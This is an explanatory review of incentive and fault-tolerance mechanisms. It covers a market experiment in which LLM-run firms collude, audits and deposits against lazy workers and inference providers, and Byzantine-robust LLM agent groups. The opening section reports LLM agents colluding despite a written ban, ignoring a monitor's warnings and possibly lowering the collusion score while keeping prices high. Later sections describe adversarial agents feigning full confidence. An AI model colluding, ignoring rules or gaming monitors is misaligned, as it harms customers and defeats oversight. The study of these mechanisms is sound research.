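Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

- Under the first, the firms had no rules and simply tried to maximise profit.
- Under the second, each prompt contained a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, with a warning that somebody might be monitoring the firms.
- Under the third, a program monitored the market and imposed penalties according to a governance graph. This is a public file that lists every status a firm can have, such as warned, fined or suspended, and every permitted move from one status to another.

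The monitor looked for firms that changed output together, kept unusually similar outputs, specialised in one good or dominated the market for it. A first finding led to a warning. Later findings led to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200, and persistent coordination could lead to suspension for a few rounds. Two rounds of good conduct earned a credit, which reduced the fine by one level. Every round, the firms read a notice of their own status and the other firm's.

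The penalties deter collusion under the same condition as the fines in the first section. In the numerical example, each firm gains 178 a round by dividing the market. The three fines on a profit of 900 are 315, 675 and 900. They outweigh the gain if the monitor catches at least 56%, 26% and 20% of violations respectively.

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against itself and each of the other two, for a total of six pairings, and each pairing was run 15 times under each condition. The collusion score runs from 0 to 4, and 4 counts as severe.

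| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitor and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean collusion score** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| **Mean total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The monitor reduced the score in all six pairings. The written prohibition lowered the score from 3.2 to 2.4 when Grok-4 Fast played itself but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 when GPT-5 Mini played itself. The firms did not immediately obey the monitor. It acted in all but nine of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

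These results come from three models and 90 runs per condition, so they are stronger evidence than the market simulation. But the score measures specialisation and market dominance, two of the things the monitor penalised. The notices also advised firms to "diversify across commodities". Two firms could follow that advice by making both goods and still keep total output low and prices high, which would lower the score without benefiting customers. Profits did fall, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the fines themselves.

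The monitor's notices gave firms far more information than the written prohibition did, including each firm's current status and how to improve it. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered. The researchers also tuned the penalties in trial runs before the main experiment but kept the text of the prohibition fixed.

### Punishing a breach and preventing it

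Most of the rules in these studies let an agent break its commitment but leave it worse off if it does. With the mediator in the market, neither agent can withhold its goods once both have delegated a trade. In their review of earlier work, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise distinguish enforcement through monitoring and sanctions from regimentation, Singh's term for making violations impossible.

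The market paper concludes that preventing defection works better than punishing it, but its ranking only partly supports this. The monitor punished agents and still did better than communication alone, and agents that could choose their neighbours came second without fines or a mediator. Delegation was also free, while complaints and sanctions cost the agents that used them, so mediation might have ranked first because it was free to use.

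Prevention has a clear advantage against agents that fines cannot influence, such as the fixed defectors. Suspension also stops them from cheating, but only after they have done some damage.

Agents still choose whether to delegate, and one that plans to cheat can decline, so it matters what the mediator does when only one agent delegates. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the mediator cooperated on behalf of a lone delegator, that player would get 0 against a defector. In the market, the mediator can cancel the trade if only one side delegates, so the honest agent loses the deal but keeps its goods.

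A mediator can also prevent a breach only when it controls what is being exchanged. The market software held both agents' goods and could swap them simultaneously. If one agent has to deliver next month, or promises careful work that nobody can check, the mediator cannot make the swap, and the other agent must again rely on penalties or on its partner's interest in keeping its word.

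## Fines, audits or a second worker in outsourced computation

A client that sends a computation to someone else's machine often can't tell whether the answer is right without doing the work again. It can audit the worker and fine wrong answers, or pay a second worker to do the same job and compare the results. Volunteer projects faced this problem early on. In SETI@home, members of the public let their computers search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life, and earned credits that brought them nothing but status. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) recounts that somebody still released a version of the software that did no computing and returned made-up results.

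### When honest work pays

In the model of Belenkiy and colleagues, a client pays *r* for a job that costs the worker *c* to compute. A lazy worker can guess instead. Suppose guessing costs nothing and a guess is wrong with probability *e*. The client audits each result with probability *a*. If an audit finds a wrong result, the worker loses its pay and owes a fine *F*.

An honest worker earns *r* − *c*. An audit exposes a guesser with probability *ae* and costs it *r* + *F*, so a guesser earns *r* − *ae*(*r* + *F*) on average. Honest work pays at least as well when

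*ae*(*r* + *F*) ≥ *c*

This condition differs from the one for fines in the first section because the worker loses its pay as well as the fine, and an audit does not detect a guess that happens to be right.

Suppose a job costs the worker 1 to compute and pays 1.5, an audit costs the client 5, and a worker who guesses instead of computing is always wrong. With a fine of 8.5, a worker caught guessing loses 10 in pay and fine, so the client has to audit 10% of jobs to cancel the 1 saved by guessing. Pay and audits then cost the client 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 per job. With no fine, a worker caught guessing loses only the pay, so the client has to audit 67% of jobs and spends 4.83 per job. If an audit means redoing the job, the client could do all the work itself for 5 per job, so outsourcing without a fine saves it almost nothing. Hiring two workers costs 3.0 per job, plus the cost of settling any disagreement.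 Auditing one worker is cheaper than always hiring two if the fine is above about 1.8.

In Belenkiy and colleagues' scheme, the client gives jobs only to workers with enough credit to cover the fine. A new worker would therefore need 8.5 in credit, nearly the pay for six jobs, before it could start.

Many guesses are also more likely to be right than the example assumes. A worker who always reports that a stretch of radio data contains no alien signal will nearly always be right. If a guess is right half the time and the fine is 8.5, the client has to audit 20% of jobs. Without a fine, even auditing every job is not enough, because a guesser saves 1 and loses only 0.75 on average. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore have the worker return a hash, a short code computed from its intermediate results. A worker that skips the computation has practically no chance of producing the right hash, so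 *e* is close to 1 again.

Because the client may not know what computing costs the worker, Belenkiy and colleagues set the fine high enough that guessing earns nothing, which means replacing *c* with *r* in the condition. In the example, this raises audits from 10% to 15% of jobs and the client's cost from 2.0 to 2.25.

The stricter condition also helps against Byzantine workers, which want to do damage. At 10% audits, a worker that returns only wrong answers earns 0.5 per job on average, as much as an honest one, and can stay in the system indefinitely. At 20% it loses 0.5 on each wrong answer, but it can make up the loss by doing some jobs properly. By Belenkiy and colleagues' formula, it can get three quarters of its answers wrong and still break even. A fine of 37.5, or 25 times the pay, would reduce that to 19%. A fine that is large enough to deter lazy workers may therefore do little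 to stop Byzantine ones.

### Two workers and the same lazy answer

Suppose the client always hires two workers and audits only if their answers differ. The table gives the row worker's payoff with the fine of 8.5, assuming that two lazy workers return the same answer.

| | Other computes | Other is lazy |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Be lazy** | −8.5 | 1.5 |

A worker does much better by computing if the other worker computes, but earns 1 more by being lazy if the other is lazy. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both workers prefer the one in which they are lazy and the client unknowingly accepts a wrong answer. Asking for a hash makes this outcome harder to reach, because the workers must then agree on a false code or use the same faulty program.

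A few workers that always compute can remove the lazy equilibrium. If a share *h* of workers is honest, a lazy worker meets an honest partner with probability *h*, which replaces the audit probability. An honest share of 10% is enough with a fine of 8.5, but a share of 1% requires a fine of 98.5. Larger groups lower the fine needed, because the probability that at least one of the other *m* − 1 workers is honest is 1 − (1 − *h*)^(*m* − 1). With five workers and an honest share of 10%, this probability is 34% and a fine of 1.4 is enough, but the client then pays 7.5 per job. Belenkiy and colleagues contrast the small honest share their scheme needs with the 60% or more that voting systems typically assume.

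The client can also offer a bounty to a worker whose answer proves right when its partner's is wrong. A worker with a lazy partner then earns 0.5 plus the bounty by computing, which is more than the 1.5 it would earn by being lazy too if the bounty is above 1. Belenkiy and colleagues recommend a bounty of at least the full pay, 1.5, again because the client may not know the cost of computing. In a dispute, the client spends 5 on the audit, 1.5 on the honest worker's pay and 1.5 on the bounty, and the fine of 8.5 covers the total of 8. If the bounty works as intended, the workers never disagree and the client never pays it.

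Occasional audits of matching answers work too. If no worker is reliably honest, auditing 10% of matching pairs removes the lazy equilibrium, but the total cost is 3.5, compared with 2.0 for auditing a single worker. If 5% of workers are honest, auditing 5.3% of matching pairs is enough. The formula Belenkiy and colleagues give for this combination would require only 0.6%, but it appears to be wrong because it uses the chance that any two workers disagree instead of the chance that a lazy worker has an honest partner.

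### The cheapest mix of audits and duplicates

The client can save money by sending only some jobs to a second worker. Pham, Khouzani and Cid (2014) derive the cheapest combination of pay, fines, audits and duplicate jobs when the fine is capped, in *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation*. Khouzani, Pham and Cid restate the result in *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion* and extend it to workers that communicate. Their client sends a random selection of jobs to two workers without telling either that the job is duplicated. If the answers differ, both workers pay the fine.

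With a pay of 1.5 and a fine of 8.5, the client needs to duplicate only one job in 19. Those 19 jobs take 20 assignments, and two of the 20 belong to the duplicated job, so each worker faces a 10% chance of comparison. This deters guessing as effectively as auditing 10% of jobs, but costs 1.58 per job instead of 2.0. With no fine, the client has to duplicate every second job, which costs 2.25 per job, compared with 4.83 for audits. Duplication is cheaper here because a second worker costs 1.5 while an audit costs 5, and because one comparison checks two workers.

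The optimal contract also lowers the pay to 1, the cost of computing. The client's cost then falls to 1.06 per job with the fine and 2.0 without it. If the client could use only audits, its lowest costs would be 1.53 with the fine and 4.47 without it. The audit-only contract without a fine sets the pay at 2.24 because a worker with more to lose needs less checking, so the client has to audit only 45% of jobs.

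Khouzani and colleagues find that the client should use only duplication if an audit costs at least as much as computing the job. If an audit costs no more than half as much, the client should add duplicates only once it has used up its audit capacity. Between these two levels, the choice depends on the largest fine the client can collect. For example, if an audit costs 0.6 and the client can audit as often as it likes, duplication is cheaper for fines above 2.

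In the model, workers are sometimes lazy but never make mistakes. With real workers, fining both when they disagree would sometimes punish an honest worker for its partner's error, and a payment of 1 would not cover that risk.

### Workers that communicate

Random duplication works only if workers can't tell which jobs have a second recipient. If they find out, they can compute those jobs and guess the rest, and two workers with the same job may agree on a false answer. The table uses Khouzani and colleagues' formulas to give the client's lowest cost per job in the example, assuming the client can choose the pay and there is no limit on how often it audits.

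| What the workers can do | Fine of up to 8.5 | No fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither of these** | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| **Find out which jobs have a second recipient** | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| **Also agree on a false answer** | 1.53 | 4.47 |
| **Also agree on a false answer, but the client offers a bounty** | 1.53 | 2.00 |

Two workers that coordinate their answers behave like one, so the client gains nothing by paying the second. Without a bounty, the best contract uses a single worker and audits. A bounty makes the second worker useful when the fine is small, because each worker can gain by betraying the other. With no fine, the client must promise a worker that exposes its partner at least 2, including the ordinary pay, and must be able to audit every job on which the two disagree. With a fine of 8.5, auditing one worker is cheaper than hiring two, so the client does not need a bounty.

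Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro (2013), in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion*, also found cases in which a single worker is best. In their model, the client either verifies the answers or accepts the majority's, and workers may belong to secret groups whose members all compute or all cheat. If the client must be certain of getting a correct result and can choose only the number of workers, it should hire one and sometimes verify the answer. In a volunteer project, an arbitrarily small probability of verification is enough, while a company that buys computing time may have to verify often. If the company can set the fine rather than the number of workers, the best arrangement depends on the other costs. The model assumes that verifying an answer is cheaper than computing it, an assumption that also favours audits in Khouzani and colleagues'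 model.

Colluding workers are sometimes easier to deter than separate ones. In the 2013 model, a group that chooses to be honest computes the job once and shares the cost. If three colluding workers do the job in the example, cheating saves them 1 in total, but an audit that exposes all three costs them 30. Auditing 3.3% of jobs would therefore be enough to deter them. However, the client has paid 4.5 for one computation.

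In long-running projects, workers can also punish each other. In *Multi-round Master-Worker Computing* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues, 2015), the client announces how many different answers it received in each round. If there was more than one, every worker stops computing for good. The fine for each cheater is multiplied by the number of cheaters. With three workers and the costs in the paper's example, the client has to verify between 5.4% and 8.8% of rounds. Workers can gain by cheating if it verifies less often, but if it verifies more often, a worker does better to keep computing even after the others have stopped, so the threat to stop is not credible.

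This arrangement seems dangerous for the client because, once the workers stop computing, they may all return the same false answer, which the client accepts more than 90% of the time. The model excludes accidental errors, but a single one would set off the punishment. Fernández Anta and colleagues note that punishment needs to last only long enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

### Contracts that set two providers against each other

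In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), Dong, Wang and colleagues designed a bounty scheme for a client that hires two cloud providers. It uses smart contracts, which are programs on a public ledger that hold money and pay it out automatically. Each provider puts down a deposit. If the providers' answers match, the client pays both and returns their deposits. If the answers differ, a trusted third party redoes the job. A provider that cheated loses its deposit, which covers the third party's fee, and an honest partner receives the rest.

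The deposit has to exceed the cost of computing plus the third party's fee. In the example, with a fee of 5, it must be above 6. The table uses a deposit of 8.5.

| | Other computes | Other gives the agreed false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | 0.5 | 4 |
| **Give the agreed false answer** | −8.5 | 1.5 |

Each provider now does better by computing, whatever the other does. If both cheat, each earns 1.5, but a provider that computes while the other cheats earns 4. For the providers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means cheating the client together.

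Dong and colleagues then show how the providers could escape it with a contract of their own. A ringleader offers its partner a bribe, for example 0.5, and each puts up a second deposit that it loses if it doesn't give the agreed false answer. If this deposit is above 12, each does better by giving the false answer, whatever the other does. The ringleader then earns 1.0 and its partner 2.0, which is more than either would earn by working honestly.

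The client responds by offering immunity and a reward to the first provider that reports the collusion. The informer submits the agreed false answer, so it keeps its second deposit, and sends the correct answer to the client separately. The client then calls in the third party, compensates the informer for its loss and pays the reward. The informer ends up with 4.5, compared with 2.0 for staying loyal, while the ringleader loses 9. A rational ringleader expects this and never offers the bribe. To discourage false reports, the client requires the informer to deposit 5, which it loses if the other provider turns out to be honest.

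Dong and colleagues ran the contracts on Ethereum, a public ledger that can run such contracts as programs. The main contract cost $0.65 to run without a dispute and $0.88 with one, and the informer's contract cost $0.53. The client therefore spends nearly all of its money on paying the two providers.

The scheme needs an honest client, a trusted third party and jobs with one correct answer. It treats accidents like fraud, so a provider whose hardware fails would lose 8.5. Providers also have to lock up a deposit for every job in progress. Most importantly, the two providers need different owners. A firm that secretly ran both would earn 3.0 by submitting the same false answer twice and at most 2.0 by working honestly. Neither the bounty nor the reward for informing would tempt it, because it would lose 4.5 if one of its providers betrayed the other. The client would again have to audit matching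 answers.

### Copied answers

Küpçü and Safavi-Naini (2021), in *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation*, point out that when a smart contract collects two answers and compares them automatically, a lazy worker can see its partner's answer and copy it without the partner's consent. In their example, the copier earns 1.5 instead of 0.5 and runs no risk as long as its partner computes honestly. They argue that this attack defeats all earlier incentive schemes with proofs of correctness once a smart contract automates them. Dong and colleagues' design seems less exposed, because each provider posts a sealed version of its answer and sends the answer itself privately to the client, but the client then has to compare the answers.

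Küpçü and Safavi-Naini's own scheme combines rewards, fines and a bounty with two ways of checking responses that take little computation, and its only equilibrium is for both workers to compute. The scheme discourages copying but doesn't make it impossible. *Delegate* (Biçer and Küpçü, 2026) prevents copying by having each worker first commit to its answer, which means submitting it sealed so that nobody else can read it and the worker can't change it later. The workers open their answers only after all of them have submitted. *Delegate* also allows more than two workers and includes a proof of security against workers that collaborate fully.

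### Sampling and deposits for language-model inference

Inference means running a trained model to answer a query. A provider that has promised to run a large model can save money by running a smaller one, and the customer may not notice. Several recent schemes use audits, deposits and repeat runs to prevent this.

Checking a language model's answer can cost much less than checking did in the earlier example. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a checker that already has the answer can run all the tokens through the model at once. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a check at about 1% of the cost of producing the answer. Its formula gives this figure only when the prompt makes up 1% of the text, so the saving may be smaller for long prompts. If a check cost 0.01 in the example, the client could check every answer for a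 total of 1.51 per job and would not need a fine.

Someone still has to check the answers, and because most are honest, a lazy checker can approve them all without looking. Wang and colleagues make checkers submit randomly chosen internal values of the model, which they can't know without running it. The jobs also look the same to providers and checkers, and checkers seal their results before revealing them. If a small group of checkers approves a false answer, a newly selected group can review the case once. This works only if most checkers in the whole network are honest.

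*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that penalises providers only after a formal dispute. In its light audits, a few randomly chosen checkers run a query again. They can't penalise the provider, so these audits serve mainly to make providers expect inspection. If someone formally disputes an answer, a committee runs the query again, and at least two thirds must agree on the result. A provider whose output differs from the committee's loses stake (a deposit), part of which goes to the challenger and the committee.

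A client can identify a dishonest provider by auditing relatively few queries. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives an example in which a provider cheats on 10% of queries and an audit recognises a bad answer only 1% of the time. About 3,000 audits are enough to catch the provider with 95% probability, whether it answers a million queries or a billion. But by then the provider may have saved money on many queries. To deter it, the penalty has to outweigh the total saving, so a fine based on one bad answer would be far too small.

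Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, found a related weakness in schemes that slash (automatically take) only part of a provider's stake after a failed audit. The usual test is whether the audit rate, times the share of the stake slashed, times the stake, is at least what the provider saves by cheating once. If the provider saves 1, the audit rate is 1% and each failed audit costs it 20% of its stake, a stake of 500 just passes, but one failed audit reduces that stake to 400. The expected loss from cheating is then only 0.8, so cheating pays from then on.

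The initial stake therefore has to be larger. If the arrangement has a 95% chance of continuing after each round, Shang and colleagues' formula requires a stake of at least 519 instead of 500. At 99% it requires 599, and the minimum grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%, because a provider that expects to stay longer has more rounds in which to profit from a reduced stake.

Shang and colleagues applied the model to three services that all pass the usual test. They estimate that, at a continuation probability of 95%, cheating would raise a provider's earnings by 5.4–8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6–3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5–2.5% on Sertn.

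These estimates depend on how often providers leave and how often they are audited. Shang and colleagues treat a round as one day and use continuation probabilities of 92% to 98%, but they also report that only 0.5% to 1.5% of providers leave each day. That implies probabilities of about 98.5% to 99.5% and a larger problem. On the other hand, their model allows at most one audit a day. At an audit rate of 1%, a provider that cheated on 1,000 queries a day would fail about ten audits on the first day. If each failure took 20% of its remaining stake, it would have about a tenth left. A rule that expels providers whose stake falls below a minimum would then work quickly, although Shang and colleagues conclude from their model that it makes almost no difference.

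Taking the whole stake after the first failed audit would also close the gap, but it would severely penalize an honest provider with a hardware fault. Shang and colleagues instead propose auditing providers with bad records more often, taking more of their stake and releasing stakes gradually. In their simulations, this reduced the profit from cheating by 31–54%, so cheating remained profitable.

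## Replicated agents that outvote faulty ones

In the previous section, a client hired a second worker to make cheating unprofitable. Extra workers can also protect a client from failures that payments don't prevent, such as a fault in one worker's hardware. The client gives the same task to several agents, called replicas, and accepts the answer that most of them return.

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three with probability 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time.

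Now suppose that half of each agent's errors come from a cause common to all three, such as a mistake in a reference book they all use. All three are then wrong together 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each agent errs independently 5.3% of the time, which brings its overall error rate to 10%. At least two agents err in 0.8% of those cases, so the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time overall.

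| Agents | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors common |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 10% |
| **3** | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| **5** | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| **7** | 0.3% | 5.0% |

Adding agents removes nearly all independent errors but none of the errors the agents share. If a question has many possible answers, independent errors also tend to differ, so the client may see three different answers and know that something is wrong. A shared error can lead every agent to give the same wrong answer.

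### Agreement among the replicas

If a reliable client counts the answers, 2*f* + 1 replicas can outvote *f* faulty ones, so three are enough for one fault. More are needed when the replicas have to agree among themselves. Suppose several machines keep copies of an account that holds 100, and two payments of 80 arrive at almost the same moment. Only the first payment can go through. If two machines that are both working correctly process the payments in different orders, their records will no longer match.

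Byzantine agents get their name from the classic version of this problem, which Lamport, Shostak and Pease described in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Generals around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

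Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why three generals can't cope with a single traitor. Lieutenant 1 is ordered to attack, but lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. If lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, he may have sent different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which is true, so he has to attack in both cases. But when the commander is the traitor, lieutenant 2 is loyal and by the same reasoning obeys his own order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

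Lamport and colleagues prove that, without signatures, agreement is possible only if more than two thirds of the members are loyal. Tolerating *f* traitors therefore takes at least 3*f* + 1 members, or four for one traitor and seven for two. If fewer were enough, three generals could tolerate one traitor by each simulating up to *f* members, which is impossible.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, since lieutenant 2 can't invent a signed order from the commander. But this solution needs a deadline after which a missing message counts as never sent. On a network with unpredictable delays, a replica can't tell whether another replica is slow or has stopped, so tolerating *f* faulty replicas takes 3*f* + 1 in total, even with signatures.

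A replica can't wait for all 3*f* + 1 replicas to respond, because *f* of them may never reply. It has to act once it has heard from 2*f* + 1, a group known as a quorum. Any two quorums share at least 2(2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1 replicas. At most *f* replicas are faulty, so at least one of the shared replicas is honest, and an honest replica doesn't support two conflicting decisions. For example, if one of four replicas may be faulty, any two groups of three share at least two replicas, so at least one shared replica is honest. Three replicas would be too few, because two groups of two might share only the faulty replica, which could support both decisions.

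### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance with four replicas

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented an algorithm that tolerates Byzantine replicas and is fast enough for practical use. The replicas agree on the order in which they carry out clients' requests. Suppose at most one of four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, is faulty. Replica 0 is currently the primary, so it proposes the order.

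1. The client sends its request to the primary.
2. In the pre-prepare phase, the primary gives the request a number, say 7, and sends both to the other three replicas.
3. In the prepare phase, each of those three checks that it hasn't accepted a different request as number 7, then announces its acceptance to all the others. A replica counts the request as prepared once it knows of three supporters, one of which is the primary.
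4. In the commit phase, each replica that counts the request as prepared announces this to all the others. Once a replica has three such announcements, including its own, it carries out the request as soon as it has finished numbers 1 to 6.
5. Each replica sends its result to the client, which accepts a result when two replicas have returned it. At least one of the two must be honest.

If replica 3 is faulty and sends nothing, the other three still form a quorum at every step. A faulty primary might, for example, send one payment to replica 1 as number 7 and a conflicting payment to replicas 2 and 3 under the same number. Replica 1's payment then has at most two supporters, replica 1 and the primary, so only the other payment can go ahead. If no request gets enough support within a time limit, the replicas make the next replica the primary.

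The commit phase protects decisions when the primary changes. After the prepare phase, a replica has proof that no other request can become number 7 under the current primary, but it may be the only honest replica with that proof. Once it has three commit announcements, at least two honest replicas have the proof. A new primary must receive messages from three of the four replicas before it starts. At least one of those three is an honest replica with the proof, so the new primary keeps the request as number 7.

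Every replica does the full work of the request, and exchanging messages adds to that work. With *n* replicas, the three phases take up to 2*n*(*n* − 1) messages per request, which is 24 for four replicas, 84 for seven and 180 for ten.

### Honest models that give different answers

The algorithm settles the order of the requests but doesn't check the results, and it relies on honest replicas all computing the same thing. Babay (2020) explains in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a lecture on the algorithm, that servers go through the same sequence of states if they start in the same state and apply deterministic updates in the same order.

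Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two honest replicas can answer the same question differently. A client that waits for two identical replies may never get them. It can instead compare only the final number or option, but honest models differ on these too. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports pilot tests in which the same mix of seven agents answered the same ten maths questions in several runs. Before the agents communicated, between 63% and 71% of their answers were right.

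Honest errors also reduce the number of hostile agents that a group can tolerate. If four honest models are each independently wrong 10% of the time, two or more are wrong on 5.2% of questions. If one of the four is hostile, at least one of the three honest models is wrong on 27% of questions, and the hostile one can copy that error to produce two matching wrong replies.

Some systems therefore look for the best answer instead of matching answers. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out weaknesses in letting one leader propose an answer and the others vote on it. If agents support any answer better than their own, the fourth-best of seven answers can win with four votes, from the leader and the three agents with worse answers. A hostile leader can also waste a round.

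In Jo and Park's system, worker agents answer separately and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, including factual errors and logical consistency. The system combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 78, 80 and 82 and two hostile ones give it 0, the median is 78, while the average is 48. The method works only if most evaluators are honest and able to recognise a good answer.

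### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues report good results with six of seven agents (85.7%) faulty, whereas the bound for Byzantine agreement would allow only two faulty agents. In their system, each agent has a confidence score and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's score is higher. The system then selects the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties, so it can select a confident agent's answer over one shared by six less confident agents.

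The researchers measured confidence by asking the models to state it and by training a classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was right. When the group used the classifier's scores, it chose the right answer to all ten maths questions and all ten safety questions, regardless of which agents could communicate. When it used stated confidence, it got 90% to 100% of the maths questions right but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

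These "faulty" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside the stronger GPT-4o mini. They tried to answer correctly and reported their confidence honestly. The researchers picked questions that the stronger model usually got right and the weaker one often got wrong. In the tests with the classifier, exactly one answer in seven was right at the start, so the classifier mainly had to identify the stronger model. In the maths tests with stated confidence, 59% to 70% of the initial answers were right, so the "faulty" agents must often have been right too.

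The result doesn't contradict the bound, because the tasks are different. In classical agreement, "attack" and "retreat" are both acceptable, and a recipient can't tell from an order whether its sender is loyal. An answer to a maths problem is right or wrong regardless of how many agents support it, so one agent with the right answer can persuade others that can check it. For example, a single honest agent among a thousand is enough to factor a large number, because anybody can check the factors by multiplying them. If several answers were acceptable and the agents all had to act on the same one, they would still need an agreement protocol.

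### Agents that judge each other's answers

If a system trusts the confidence its agents state, an adversary can exploit it by claiming to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested Zheng and colleagues' system with adversaries that sent a weaker model's answers and a confidence of 1. They compared it with their own system, in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. In every round, an agent discards up to *F* answers that it scores below its own, then reconsiders its answer based on the rest.

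The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds, with all seven agents in contact. Each group had four of these agents. In the HMMT test, the other three were adversaries. In the remaining tests, one of the three was an adversary and two were weaker honest models.

| Questions | Strong model | Agents trust stated confidence | Agents score answers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
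| **100 problems from MATH** | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| **30 common-sense questions** | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| **AIME 2025, a maths competition** | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| **HMMT 2025, a maths competition** | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

Scoring prevented the collapse, but the strong agents still became slightly less accurate in all four tests. In the HMMT test, a vote on the initial answers would have been right every time, because four of the seven agents started with the correct answer to every problem. After six rounds of discussion, the majority was right 93% of the time. The discussion took 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a vote. Discussion was more useful with smaller open models on a larger set of maths problems, where the strong agents improved from 68% to 72% and the weaker honest ones from 42% to 55%.

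Lee and colleagues' own system ignores stated confidence, so these tests exposed it only to ordinary wrong answers. An adversary that argued persuasively for a false answer would be a harder test. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one kind of adversary, and that an overconfident agent might discard correct answers.

When only some pairs of agents can communicate, discarding answers may keep the agents from agreeing. Suppose a single link connects two groups of three agents, and each agent is allowed to discard one neighbour's answer. The agents at either end of the link could discard each other's answers, and the two groups might then settle on different answers.

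Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (*F* + 1)-robust. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside its group. In the example, no agent has more than one neighbour outside its group, so the network isn't 2-robust. In an (*F* + 1)-robust network, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others after each agent discards up to *F* neighbours. Seven agents that can all communicate with each other form a 4-robust network, which is enough for *F* = 3.

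This condition keeps the agents connected but doesn't help them recognise a right answer. All the networks in the experiments satisfied it, so the results don't show how much it matters.

### Failures that coincide

A common cause can make more replicas fail at once than any fault bound allows. Four copies of the same program will all fail on an input that triggers a bug. One response is to have different people write each version. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested this idea in the 1980s with 27 programs written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

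A model by Eckhardt and Lee offers an explanation, which is that some questions are hard for every agent. Suppose no agent ever gets the easier half of the questions wrong, and each is wrong on 20% of the harder half. Each agent is then wrong 10% of the time overall. Even if the agents err independently on each question, a majority of three is wrong 5.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% if all the questions were equally hard.

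Voting can even increase the error rate. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of error on one question in six and is always right on the rest. Each agent is then wrong 10% of the time overall, but a majority of three is wrong 10.8% of the time, and the error rate approaches 16.7% as more agents are added.

Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A client that hires the best model from each of several developers may therefore get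 less independence than it expects.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A client that doesn't know which model is best might still prefer a majority vote, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only 0.746. Some of the vote's disadvantage comes from giving weak models the same weight as strong ones. Correlated errors must also matter, because if the models' errors were independent, the majority would have been wrong on at most about 2% of questions, instead of 16%.

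On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the client can't know which one, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Some shared errors came from the questions themselves. Two of the ten hardest referred to a legal document that the researchers hadn't given to the models, and any additional replicas would have lacked it too.

Repeated answers from a single model share its biases. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities. Using 30 copies of a model instead of one reduced error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the copies' errors had been independent and had no common bias on any question. The copies' answers varied independently around the model's typical answer to each question, but that typical answer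 was often far off, and averaging can't correct it.

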